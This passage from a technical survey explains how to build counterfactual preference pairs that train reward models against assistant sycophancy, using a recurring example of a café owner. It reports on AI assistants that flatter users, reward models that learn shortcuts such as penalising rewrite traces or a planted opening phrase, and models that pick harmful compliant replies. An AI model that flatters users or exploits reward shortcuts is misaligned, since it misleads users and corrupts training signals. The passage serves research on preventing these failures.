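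The man would probably be delighted in the rejected branch, where the assistant flatters him, and disappointed in the chosen one. The preference model could then learn to penalise conversations in which the user is happy.

Some change in the user is realistic. For example, a man who hears that his plan is brilliant may sign a lease. A developer can also hardly study dependence on an assistant if the user never changes. But a simulator may also change facts about the user that the assistant could not have affected.

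When a language model simulates a user, it fills in whatever its instructions leave open, using everything in the conversation so far. The simulated user can therefore become a different person depending on what the assistant says, which *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls user drift. In the paper's illustration, two simulated users both start as a 30-year-old man. One talks to a technical fitness coach and becomes a serious athlete, while the other talks to a less technical coach and becomes someone less active. Any difference in their satisfaction may come from their being different people rather than from the coaching.

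To detect drift, the researchers asked simulated users about things that a conversation shouldn't change, such as their race or whether they had already heard of the book under discussion. They then compared the answers under two versions of the assistant:

distance = ½ × sum over all answers of |share giving that answer in version 1 − share giving it in version 2|

Suppose 30% of simulated café owners in the flattering branches say they have run a restaurant before, compared with 50% in the frank branches. The distance between the branches is 0.2, but it should be close to zero, allowing for chance. Lin and colleagues found substantial distances in surveys and in conversations where the assistant praised or criticised a book or film, although two of the smaller models showed very little drift in the film conversations.

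Giving the simulator a fuller description of the user often reduced drift. In the survey experiment, adding facts related to the question reduced it, but adding general facts such as income and region initially made it worse for several models. The café owner's experience of running a business would probably be more useful to include than his age.

These details also have to come from the right part of the source conversation. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) criticise the common practice of taking a user's profile from a finished conversation. If the original assistant was unhelpful, the profile may describe the user as easily frustrated, and the simulated user may then get angry at a helpful assistant.

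Tennenholtz and colleagues give an example with two products, one that sells 80% of the time when recommended and one that sells 20% of the time. An assistant recommends them equally often, so half its conversations end in a sale. If a simulator is trained with those outcomes as labels, it produces sales 50% of the time when a new assistant always recommends the first product, although the true rate is 80%. They suggest describing only what was true before the conversation, or updating the user's state at each turn from what has happened so far.

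### Fixed, reacting or real users

A developer can avoid user drift by keeping the user's messages the same in both branches. Suppose the café owner's second message in the source conversation is "Winter is only three months. Is that really a problem?" Each way of handling his messages has a different cost:

| Design | What stays the same | What may become implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Write the user's messages in advance | Every word he writes | He mentions winter after a flattering reply that left it out |
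| Let a simulated user react | The conversation before the cut and any description of him | His experience or personality changes with the assistant's replies |
| Rewrite only the assistant's turns in a real conversation | A real person's words and most of the assistant's content | He defends his plan to an assistant that has just called it brilliant |

A user's fixed messages often stop making sense when the replies before them change. In *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021), Li, Gao and colleagues examined 100 conversations in which one person had asked another about a text. When they replaced the original answers with a model's, 23% of the later questions became invalid. Of these, 44.0% referred to something the new conversation didn't identify, 39.1% didn't fit its flow, and 16.9% now had a different correct answer. One question was whether Billy Graham retired after his mumps diagnosis,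 though the model's answer hadn't mentioned mumps. The rate could be different for personal advice. If only the flattering branches contained such mismatches, a preference model could learn to detect the mismatches instead of the flattery.

Messages that make sense on their own, like those Graf and colleagues generated, reduce the problem. "Should I tell my boss this week?" would fit either branch. An objection that fits both is harder to write, because people usually object to something the assistant has said.

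*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses fixed messages from conversations in which a user pressures the assistant for five turns. It splits each conversation into five training examples and fills in the earlier assistant turns with synthetic replies. In two of its three settings, a policy that never changed its answer would score well, so the test can't always distinguish good judgement from stubbornness.

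Rewriting the assistant's turns in a real conversation keeps the user's words authentic, and small edits are less likely to make those words irrelevant. But the assistant's warning about winter has to stay in both versions, or the user's next message won't make sense. So this design can add compliments, but it can't easily produce an assistant that hides bad news.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* instead uses the real follow-up, by having a model revise the earlier reply in response to it. The follow-up might complain about something the revision has fixed, so a developer would have to end the conversation at the revised reply, and the pair would then differ in only one turn.

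*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise by generating two conversations from matching outlines, which set the subject of each user message but not its wording. The outline for the worse conversation also specifies one flaw in one turn. In the better conversation, the user creates the same opportunity for the flaw, but the assistant responds properly. Another model checks that the flaw appears only where planned.

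In the café example, both outlines could have the man ask for an opinion, mention his friends' enthusiasm and then ask about the lease, in words that suit each branch. A developer could plan for the assistant to give in gradually instead of making one mistake.

Tang and colleagues built their pairs to test judges, and let the conversations differ in more than the flaw so that a judge couldn't find the flaw just by comparing the texts. A preference model scores each conversation separately and can't make that comparison, so a developer could match the branches more closely. Matching outlines seem the most promising design for a trait like giving way under pressure, while fixed messages are probably good enough for changes in tone.

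### How realistic simulated users are

Even with an outline, a simulated user has to react believably, and Huang's GPT-based simulator often didn't. When the assistant agreed with a mistaken user, real users pushed back in 12.2% of cases, while the simulator did so in 58.1%. In one conversation, a user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user refuted it.

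A simulated café owner might likewise respond to praise by pointing out that he can pay only five months' rent. The flattering branch would then include the warning, but from the user instead of the assistant. Huang found that showing the simulator real users' replies to similar messages didn't make its pushback depend more on whether the assistant agreed. Telling the simulator to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, reduced pushback after mistaken agreement from 56.6% to 41.3% in a separate sample.

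Simulated users can also be too easy to please, and a user who is satisfied with everything puts little pressure on an assistant to become more sycophantic. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations and found that simulated users tended to give more positive feedback and reveal more about themselves. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when given a detailed persona. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and also describes the simulators as excessively cooperative.

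Simulators trained on real users' messages tend to be more realistic. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by training policies against different simulators and having 283 people use the resulting policies. The policy trained against a model told to play a user won 50.6% of comparisons with the original policy, which is no clear improvement. The policy trained against a simulator that had learned from real messages won 58.1%. In automated tests, a larger role-playing model didn't close the gap. The experiment used reinforcement learning with scores from language models, so it doesn't show how much a better simulator would improve counterfactual pairs.

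Checking a simulator is difficult too. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model graded users' messages and gave simulated users a higher average score than the human reference conversations (0.851 versus 0.772), partly because the simulated conversations were longer. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users and found that three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six. The combined scores even favoured users told to accept broken work. For pairs about flattery, a developer could instead adapt Huang's comparison of real and simulated pushback.

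## Adding the pairs to human preference data

Developers usually mix counterfactual pairs into a larger human preference dataset, because the trait the pairs target is only a small part of what people want from an assistant. The human labels may already reward or penalise that trait. The effect of adding the synthetic pairs then depends on their number and on whether the preference model learns the intended difference from them.

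### How many pairs to add

Suppose a human preference dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one reply flatters the user and the other doesn't, and people chose the flattering reply 600 times. These numbers are invented, and the preference model is the simplest possible one, with a single weight for flattery and nothing else. The Bradley–Terry formula fits best when the predicted probability equals the observed share, which gives:

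weight on flattery = ln(times the flattering reply won / times the plain reply won) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The developer now adds synthetic pairs that always reject the flattering version:

| Synthetic pairs added | Flattering reply won | Plain reply won | Weight on flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 0.41 |
| 200 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 500 | 600 | 900 | −0.41 |

In this example, adding 200 pairs removes the effect of flattery on the preference model's scores, and adding 500 makes flattery lower a score by as much as it used to raise it. A label by construction shows only which response is better, not by how much, so the strength of the preference here depends on the number of pairs, and the developer has to decide how strong it should be.

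The number of synthetic pairs to add depends on how many human pairs differ in the trait, and hardly at all on the size of the whole dataset. If only 10 human pairs differed in flattery, and raters preferred the flattering reply in 6 of them, the same 200 synthetic pairs would give a weight of ln(6/204), or −3.5. A flattering reply would then have a 3% chance of beating an otherwise identical plain one. A developer can therefore easily add too many synthetic pairs when the trait is rare in the human data.

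Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how few added pairs can make a preference model favor a format. They removed every pair containing a list from a preference dataset, then added pairs whose chosen reply had a list and whose rejected reply was the same text without one. The original preference model scored the version with a list higher in 51% of test pairs. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the data, about 100 pairs at most, raised this to 71.5%. Ten times as many raised it only to 79.5%. For bold text, the rate rose from 57.5% to 66% when the added pairs equaled 0.35% of the data, and to 88% at 0.7%. Developers can't assume that the effect will grow steadily with the number of added pairs, so they would do better to train with several amounts and test each one.

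If a preference model has more than one weight, the synthetic pairs can also keep pushing the weights apart. Suppose the flattering reply in every human pair is also the more detailed one. The human labels then determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 0.41. The synthetic pairs differ only in flattery, and the less flattering reply is always labeled as preferred, so the loss keeps falling as the weight on flattery drops and the weight on detail rises to keep the sum at 0.41. Even a few synthetic pairs would have this effect if training continued long enough.

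Soft labels, like those Kundu and colleagues used, limit how far the synthetic pairs can shift the preference model's weights. If each synthetic label gave the plain reply a probability of 0.8, the weight on flattery would settle at −1.39 and the weight on detail at 1.79, however many pairs the developer added.

### What a tie label does

Sometimes a developer only wants the preference model to ignore a difference. A tie label does this in the same way as a soft label of 0.5, with a loss that is lowest when the two scores are equal. If *d* is the difference between the scores:

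tie loss = −½ × [ln sigmoid(*d*) + ln sigmoid(−*d*)]

The loss is 0.69 when *d* is 0 and 1.13 when *d* is 2 or −2, so each tie counts as half a win for each reply. Adding 200 ties to the 1,000 human pairs gives a weight of ln(700/500), or 0.34, and adding 1,000 gives 0.20. Ties reduce the weight more slowly than labels against flattery do, but they can't push it below zero.

People also have ties in mind when they label data, though most datasets force them to choose. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what this does to the scores. They use an older extension of the Bradley–Terry model in which a tie is a third possible outcome:

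P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + θ × e^(score of B))

When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary one; a larger θ makes ties more common. If people who would have called a tie pick at random instead, an ordinary preference model underestimates how strongly they feel about the other pairs. For example, if θ is 3, two equally good replies tie half the time, and a measured weight of 0.41 corresponds to a true weight of about 0.54. The developer in the example would be correcting a liking for flattery that is stronger than it appears from the votes.

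Liu, Ge and Zhu found that training with the extended model worked better than ordinary training when the data included ties. Language models labeled this data because few human datasets record ties.

### Borrowing replies from other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, describe a way to add ties without rewriting anything. RRM stands for robust reward model. The researchers take a prompt with its two replies and add the replies to two other prompts drawn at random. The six replies make 15 pairs, of which 14 are new:

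- Eight pairs match a reply to this prompt with a reply to another one, and the reply to this prompt counts as chosen.
- Six pairs match two replies to other prompts, and these count as ties.

For the man with the cold-soup café, a plain paragraph about his rent would beat a well-formatted guide to mending a bicycle, while the bicycle guide and an essay on tax would tie. In the original data, about 60% of the chosen replies were longer than the rejected ones, so a preference model could do fairly well by favoring longer replies. Adding the new pairs made the lengths of chosen and rejected replies much more balanced.

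Many of these pairs are too easy to be worth training on, so the researchers scored a random half of them with an ordinary preference model and kept those where the predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. Adding these to the 700,000 original pairs produced a dataset of 2.4 million.

Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from the Chat Hard category, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, while accuracy on Reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A policy trained with DPO on the new preference model's labels wrote replies averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416 and did better in comparisons adjusted for length. Leaving out the ties made little difference. The policy's length-adjusted win rate was then 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and its MT-Bench score was slightly higher.

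The researchers also planted a shortcut to see whether the method would remove it. They put "Sure, here is the response:" at the start of a tenth of the chosen replies and trained both kinds of preference model on the altered data. When the models picked the best of 8 or 64 replies, RRM was less likely than the other model to pick one with that opening. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found that RRM's use of random replies was effective.

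RRM treats anything that doesn't depend on the prompt as irrelevant, which is a drawback for work on traits. That is reasonable for length, but people probably value politeness whatever they have asked. The borrowed replies also don't show whether a flattering reply about the café is better or worse than a frank one.

### Crome

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combines ties with edited replies. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues start with about 60,000 preference pairs and expand them as follows:

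1. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads a question and its two replies and names five attributes that matter for answering it, such as accuracy or clarity. For each attribute, it lists five elements that would strengthen or weaken it.
2. The same model improves the rejected reply on one attribute at a time, and the improved version counts as better than the original. It also worsens the chosen reply on one attribute at a time, and here the original counts as better. Each pair yields ten edits.
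3. A language model checks that each edit clearly changed the attribute and left everything else alone.
4. The researchers attach pairs of replies, both original and edited, to an unrelated question and label them as ties.
5. A baseline preference model, trained only on the original pairs, scores the new ones. The researchers keep a pair if the baseline's probability is more than 0.2 away from the label.

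The fifth step keeps a pair with a chosen reply if the baseline gave that reply a probability below 0.8, and keeps a tie if the baseline's probability was below 0.3 or above 0.7. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so synthetic pairs outnumber the original ones by about five to two. In MUSIC, synthetic pairs made up less than a third of the data.

The new preference model trains on everything together:

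loss = sum over original and edited pairs of −ln sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected) + λ × sum over ties of the tie loss

The constant λ sets how much the ties matter, and Srivastava and colleagues set it to 1.

Editing a reply to make it more complete usually makes it longer too, so the preference model could learn to reward length. The ties counter this by placing the same two replies under a question that neither answers. The extra explanation is useless there, but the difference in length remains, so the tie label trains the model to ignore length. This reasoning works less well for traits such as rudeness, because an insulting reply about soup is still worse than a polite one even if the user asked about bicycle tyres. A developer who wanted to discourage rudeness should probably leave such pairs out of the ties.

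A published example shows how hard it is to change one attribute at a time. The prompt is a request for a table of two causes of global warming. To make the chosen reply less accurate, the editor wrote that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter". To make it less clear, the editor deleted the explanation that these gases trap heat, along with an example about forests. The deletion also made the reply less complete, but the checking model passed it. The checking model rejected only one of the ten edits, which was meant to make the rejected reply more concise.

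The filter makes such mistakes more common among the remaining pairs, because the baseline is more likely to disagree with a wrong label than with a correct one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 edited pairs have the wrong label. If the baseline confidently agrees with 700 of the 950 correct labels and 5 of the wrong ones, the filter keeps 250 correct pairs and 45 wrong ones, and the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to about 15%. A developer should therefore inspect the pairs that survive the filter as well as the ones that enter it.

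### What Crome improved

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, using the same original data. They tested two kinds of preference model. One scores each reply separately, as in the rest of this account. The other, called pairwise, reads both replies together and predicts which is better. These are the RewardBench results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Kind of model | Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
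|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Plain | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate scores | Plain | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| Separate scores | RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Separate scores | Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

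Crome's largest advantage was in safety. It beat RRM in every category in the pairwise setting, but did worse on Chat and Chat Hard when responses were scored separately. With Qwen2.5-7B, it did worse than RRM on both chat categories in both settings. A trait like flattery would matter most in chat, so the averages may overstate Crome's usefulness for such traits.

The effects on individual categories also differed between studies. RRM improved Safety and hurt Reasoning in its original tests, but Safety fell and Reasoning rose when Srivastava and colleagues trained a pairwise RRM model on their own data. The choice of original dataset seems to matter about as much as the method.

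Crome made preference models less sensitive to changes in wording. On reWordBench, which alters prompts and replies in ways that should keep their meaning, pairwise accuracy was 60.0% with plain training, 64.7% with RRM and 72.7% with Crome. The researchers had to reconstruct this test because its developers hadn't released it. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original dataset fell from 74.6% to 74.0%.

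Srivastava and colleagues tried several kinds of tie, and all of them gave better results than training on edited pairs alone. Ties under an unrelated question did best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the rejected reply to match the content of the chosen one while keeping its original style. Ties mattered more in Crome than in RRM, perhaps because Crome's edits introduce differences of their own that the ties have to offset.

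The quality of the editing model mattered too. With Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, Crome's pairwise average was 85.2%. That was still better than RRM's, but Crome now scored lower than RRM on Chat Hard, at 68.8% against 72.0%.

In a test with harmful prompts, all three pairwise preference models chose harmful replies more often when they had more replies to choose from, though the increase was smallest with Crome. The researchers had each model pick the best of several replies and counted how often the chosen reply complied with a harmful request. With two replies to choose from, the rate was about 32% for all three methods. With 32 replies, it was 42.1% for plain training, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome.

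The original pairs that Srivastava and colleagues call human preference data come from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding edited pairs to another model's judgements. Human labels may conflict with the edits in different ways than GPT-4's labels do.

### When a preference model learns to spot rewriting

If the rewrite is always the rejected reply, a preference model can learn to penalise traces of the editing, such as tidier punctuation or a favourite phrase, instead of the flattery.

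In a mixed dataset, a preference model can learn to penalise traces of rewriting more easily than flattery. Penalising flattery would raise the loss on the 600 human pairs in which the flattering reply won, while penalising the traces would not raise the loss on any human pairs, since they contain no rewritten replies.

The table extends the earlier invented example with a second weight, for whether a machine has rewritten the reply. Each row combines the 1,000 human pairs with 500 synthetic pairs that reject flattery:

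| How the developer makes the 500 pairs | Weight on flattery | Weight on rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| The rewrite is always the rejected reply | 0.41 | Falls without limit |
| The same, plus 500 ties between a reply and a neutral rewrite of it | −0.08 | −1.06 |
| The rewrite is the rejected reply in half the pairs and the chosen one in the other half | −0.41 | 0 |
| Both replies are rewrites | −0.41 | 0 |

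In the first row, the preference model fits all 500 synthetic pairs perfectly, but its preference for flattery is unchanged. A developer who tested it on more pairs made the same way would see nearly perfect accuracy and might conclude that the training had worked.

Preference models can learn to detect rewriting. *ReMoDetect* (2024) describes training one to do this by teaching it to score machine-written text highest, human text partly rephrased by a machine second, and the original human text lowest. Some preference models are sensitive to rewriting without such training. In *ExpertGenQA* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter preference model gave machine-written questions much higher scores after they were rephrased to sound more human, with their content unchanged.

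Adding flattery in half the pairs and removing it in the other half, as in the third row, requires enough replies that already contain flattery. The filter may also discard more edits of one kind than the other, so the balance needs checking after filtering. Crome edits in both directions, using improved replies as the chosen ones and worsened replies as the rejected ones.

The fourth row uses the same principle as the double rewrite in RATE, and it also fails if the editor leaves traces only when adding flattery. The ties in the second row only partly work, because the preference model still puts some of the negative weight on rewriting instead of flattery. More ties would bring the weight on flattery closer to −0.41.

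A developer can also use the same reply as the chosen response for one prompt and the rejected response for another. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) does this for DPO. When a reply fails to do what its prompt asked, the method finds a prompt that the reply does satisfy and marks it as chosen there. For example, a glowing reply about the café would be rejected when the owner asks for an opinion and chosen when he asks for a cheerful speech for opening night. The policy then can't identify the better reply from its text alone. The final data had 1,443 pairs in the usual direction and only 282 reversed.

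Which model wrote a reply can also be a clue to its label. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), on a family of reasoning models, describes preference data that combine human-annotated pairs with synthetic ones. In the synthetic pairs, the stronger of two models wrote the bad replies and the weaker one wrote the good replies, because the pairs would otherwise have been too easy. If the roles are always assigned this way, a preference model could still learn to penalise the stronger model's style, so alternating them would be safer.

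A pairwise preference model can also learn to use a reply's position as a shortcut. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* counters this by keeping both orders of every accepted pair. It also shuffles the synthetic examples in with the ordinary ones so that each training step includes a mixture.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a synthetic test of preference models, suggests two checks that would also work for training data. The first measures how many words the chosen and rejected replies share. The second paraphrases the replies and checks whether the preference model still picks the same ones. For pairs that differ in flattery, a developer could paraphrase both replies with a different language model from the one that edited them. If accuracy drops sharply even though the flattery remains, the preference model has probably learned to recognise the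 original editing model's wording.

### Why edited data can fail to help

Researchers working on text classifiers had already found that edited examples don't always help more than ordinary ones. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited examples helped, but adding a similar number of ordinary ones helped just as much.

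Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, looked for the reason. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If a caption says two children are eating pizza, it follows that the children are eating something. An editor can reverse the answer by changing "eating" to "drinking". A classifier trained on many such edits may learn to check only the verb, and then miss the mistake when someone changes "two children" to "three children".

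One experiment compared classifiers trained on 1,400 examples each and tested on several kinds of edit. A classifier trained only on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for one trained on ordinary examples. It did worse than the ordinary classifier on edits that replaced single words (67.8% against 75.2%) and on edits involving negation (55.0% against 69.3%). Training on more kinds of edit, with the total number of examples unchanged, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

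The benefit also shrank with more examples and a better-trained model. Edited data beat ordinary data on the different dataset only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. With BERT, an older language model, edited data were about as good as ordinary data (60.2% against 59.7%), but with the better-trained RoBERTa they were worse (70.0% against 73.8%).

Edits can also strengthen an existing shortcut. Words like "not" already tended to signal a contradiction in the ordinary data, and editors strengthened this pattern by often adding "not" to create contradictions. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on examples where a negation word did not signal a contradiction.

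Preference models may avoid part of this problem. In a classifier's training data, the unedited parts of a sentence appear with both labels, so the classifier may learn to give them little weight. In a simple preference model, the features that both replies in a counterfactual pair share cancel out, so the pair doesn't change their weights. Pairs about flattery therefore shouldn't teach the model that accuracy is unimportant, although a large neural network may not separate the two as well.

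Narrow edits remain a problem. If every flattering version of the café reply opens with "brilliant", the preference model can learn to penalise that word and still reward a reply that plays down the rent. Joshi and He's results suggest that 500 pairs covering praise for the man, praise for the plan, softened warnings and unearned agreement would be more useful than several thousand that change only the opening sentence.

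### Giving less weight to suspicious human pairs

Edited replies can also be useful without becoming training pairs. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find human pairs that a preference model seems to get right for a superficial reason, then reduces the influence of those pairs.

The edits follow fixed rules, so no language model rewrites the text. One rule removes headings and bullet points, another cuts repetition, and a third replaces confident, flattering or formulaic phrases with neutral wording. A fourth shortens the chosen reply if it is much longer than the rejected one. An edited reply must keep at least 55% of the original's words, or 85% in mathematics and 75% in code, where it must also keep every number.

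During training, the current preference model scores the chosen reply, its edited versions and the rejected reply. The more an edit changes the chosen reply's lead, the less the pair counts:

weight of the pair = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − average change in the lead − a penalty for reversals)

If removing the bullet points cuts the lead from 0.5 to 0.1, the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If the edit puts the rejected reply ahead, the weight falls further, but never below 0.1.

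Applied to the 1,000 invented human pairs, this method would reduce the influence of the 600 in which people chose the flattering reply, since only those chosen replies have flattery to remove. The weight on flattery would fall from 0.41 to about 0.19. As the preference model relies less on flattery, removing it changes the scores less and those 600 pairs regain some influence, so the method can't make the model start penalizing flattery.

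Liu, Miao and colleagues trained preference models on HelpSteer3, a human-labeled dataset. On RM-Bench, a test that includes superficially attractive wrong answers, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 69.0% to 73.1%, and from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hardest comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter model improved less, from 72.2% to 74.2%, and barely changed on another test, RewardBench 2. Training required about 12% more resources. The timing of the measurements mattered, because weights calculated once before training gave 66.4%, worse than using no weights.

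The researchers also tried training on the edited pairs in addition to using them to set weights. The average score over three tests fell from 74.9% to 74.4%, and to 73.8% when the edited pairs counted for more. This drop is only weak evidence against adding counterfactual pairs that differ only in flattery, because each edited pair matched an edited chosen reply with the original rejected reply, so the two replies differed in content as well as style.

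Although rule-based edits are predictable and avoid the traces that a language model leaves, they are crude. A rule can delete "brilliant", but it can't find a sentence that makes five months' rent sound like plenty or turn a plain reply into a convincing flattering one.

*HARVE* (2026) describes a way to use a small set of contrasting pairs without further training. The method compares a preference model's activations on good replies with those on replies that exploit a known weakness, finds the directions in which they differ, and removes those directions from the weights of the layer that produces the score. It made eight preference models harder to mislead and worked better than further training on the pairs. It also avoids having to choose how many pairs to mix into the human data, but, as with ties, it could at most make a preference model ignore flattery.

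## Testing the pairs against human judgement

A developer who marks the frank reply about the cold-soup café as chosen usually assumes that people would choose it too. That assumption can be wrong even if the rewriting went as planned. Readers may not notice that one reply flatters more than the other. They may like a little flattery but not a lot, or like it when someone is grieving but not when someone is about to sign a lease. The flattering version may also be so exaggerated that no assistant would write it, in which case people's dislike of it is weak evidence of how they would judge milder, more realistic flattery.

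### How often people and models disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models with people on five features, using 100 questions for each: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' replies. For sycophancy, they generated questions that contain an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a fault.

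GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. As in RATE, the two rewrites formed the pair. Three people judged each pair. Each person chose a reply or called a tie, and gave a reason. Paid online workers in the US and UK judged four of the features. Three of the researchers judged vagueness themselves, because the questions required expert knowledge.

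The study uses two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the majority of the three people

People have a skew too, and a good model's skew should be close to theirs, but equal skews don't guarantee agreement. If people chose the flattering reply in 50 pairs out of 100 and a model chose it in the other 50, both skews would be 50%, but miscalibration would be 100% because the model would disagree with people on every pair.

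Four preference models trained on the Skywork dataset disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only 12.6% for structure, since people liked lists about as much as the models did. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people.

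People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the preference models chose it slightly less often. Three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who used judges like these to label pairs for sycophancy could train the preference model to reward it.

The human verdicts on sycophancy were also very unstable. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, leaving out ties and three-way splits. The rate was 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. Whether the raters were careless or had different tastes, three other people could easily have reached the opposite verdict on many of these pairs. Agreement was higher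 for jargon (77.3%), structure (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

### What training on such pairs changed

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the preference models. They took Skywork pairs in which neither reply showed a feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply, and kept the original chosen reply as chosen. For jargon and structure, they also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena. They trained the preference models further on each set and repeated the test. The changes below are in percentage points:

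| Feature | Synthetic pairs | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. But miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy and from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. The researchers attribute both rises to overcorrection. The preference models' skew started below people's for sycophancy and equal to it for structure, so lowering it widened the gap. Both rises are also small enough to be due to chance. The largest improvement was for vagueness, the only feature the researchers judged themselves.

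A rough calculation suggests what the preference models learned. Let *h* be the share of pairs in which people choose the version with the feature, and *m* the share in which the model does. If the model's choices were unrelated to people's choices on individual pairs, then:

miscalibration = *h* + *m* × (1 − 2*h*)

For jargon, *h* is 0.209, so a fall of 25.8 points in the model's skew would cut miscalibration by 15 points, close to the 17.0 observed. For length, the formula predicts that miscalibration falls by 5 points, against 3.4 observed. For structure, where people chose the list about 90% of the time, it predicts a rise of 8 points, against 4.7 observed. The training therefore seems to have made the models choose responses with each feature less often without teaching them much about when people like it. For sycophancy, *h* is about 0.5, so 1 − 2*h* is about zero. When people are evenly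 split, labels that always favour the same side can't bring a model closer to human judgement unless it learns which cases are exceptions.

The chosen and rejected replies in the training pairs already differed in content and quality before GPT-4o made the rejected one worse, so these were not minimal pairs either. Suppose a preference model scores the chosen reply 2 points higher and wrongly gives flattery a bonus of 0.4. Adding flattery to the rejected reply cuts the lead to 1.6. The model still ranks the pair correctly, so the correction to its scores is weak, at sigmoid(−1.6), or 0.17. In a minimal pair, where the replies differ only in flattery, the flattering reply would lead by 0.4 and the correction would be sigmoid(0.4), or 0.60, more than three times as strong.

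GPT-4o had rewritten every rejected reply and none of the chosen ones, so the models could also have learned to penalise its rewriting. This probably didn't cause the fall in skew, because GPT-4o had rewritten both versions in the test pairs, and the plain version twice.

### Whether people notice the difference

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations with a chatbot instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. On a scale from 1 to 5, readers in one sample rated the flattering version 4.09 for sycophancy on average and the challenging one 2.70. In a second sample, the averages were 3.94 and 2.92. Readers clearly noticed the difference, but the two versions were extremes sustained over a whole conversation, while the two café replies differ in only one sentence.

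Three language models also rated conversations from the same collection, and the gap between their ratings of the two chatbots was much wider. Their averages were between 4.73 and 4.91 for the flattering chatbot and between 2.34 and 2.77 for the other. They also exaggerated differences that were small in people's ratings. In the first sample, people rated the two chatbots' excitement at 3.93 and 3.51, while GPT-4's average ratings were 4.92 and 2.76. If a language model checks whether a rewrite clearly changed the trait, as in several of the methods described earlier, it may pass pairs that look much alike to people.

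Some kinds of flattery are also easier to spot than others. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users detect it by recognising stock praise such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic", while others ask about something they already know, such as the quality of their own writing, or compare the answer with other sources. A rater with two replies on a screen can recognise stock praise but usually can't make the other checks. He will notice that one reply calls the café owner a born entrepreneur but may miss that another makes five months' rent sound like plenty.

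### How much of a trait people like

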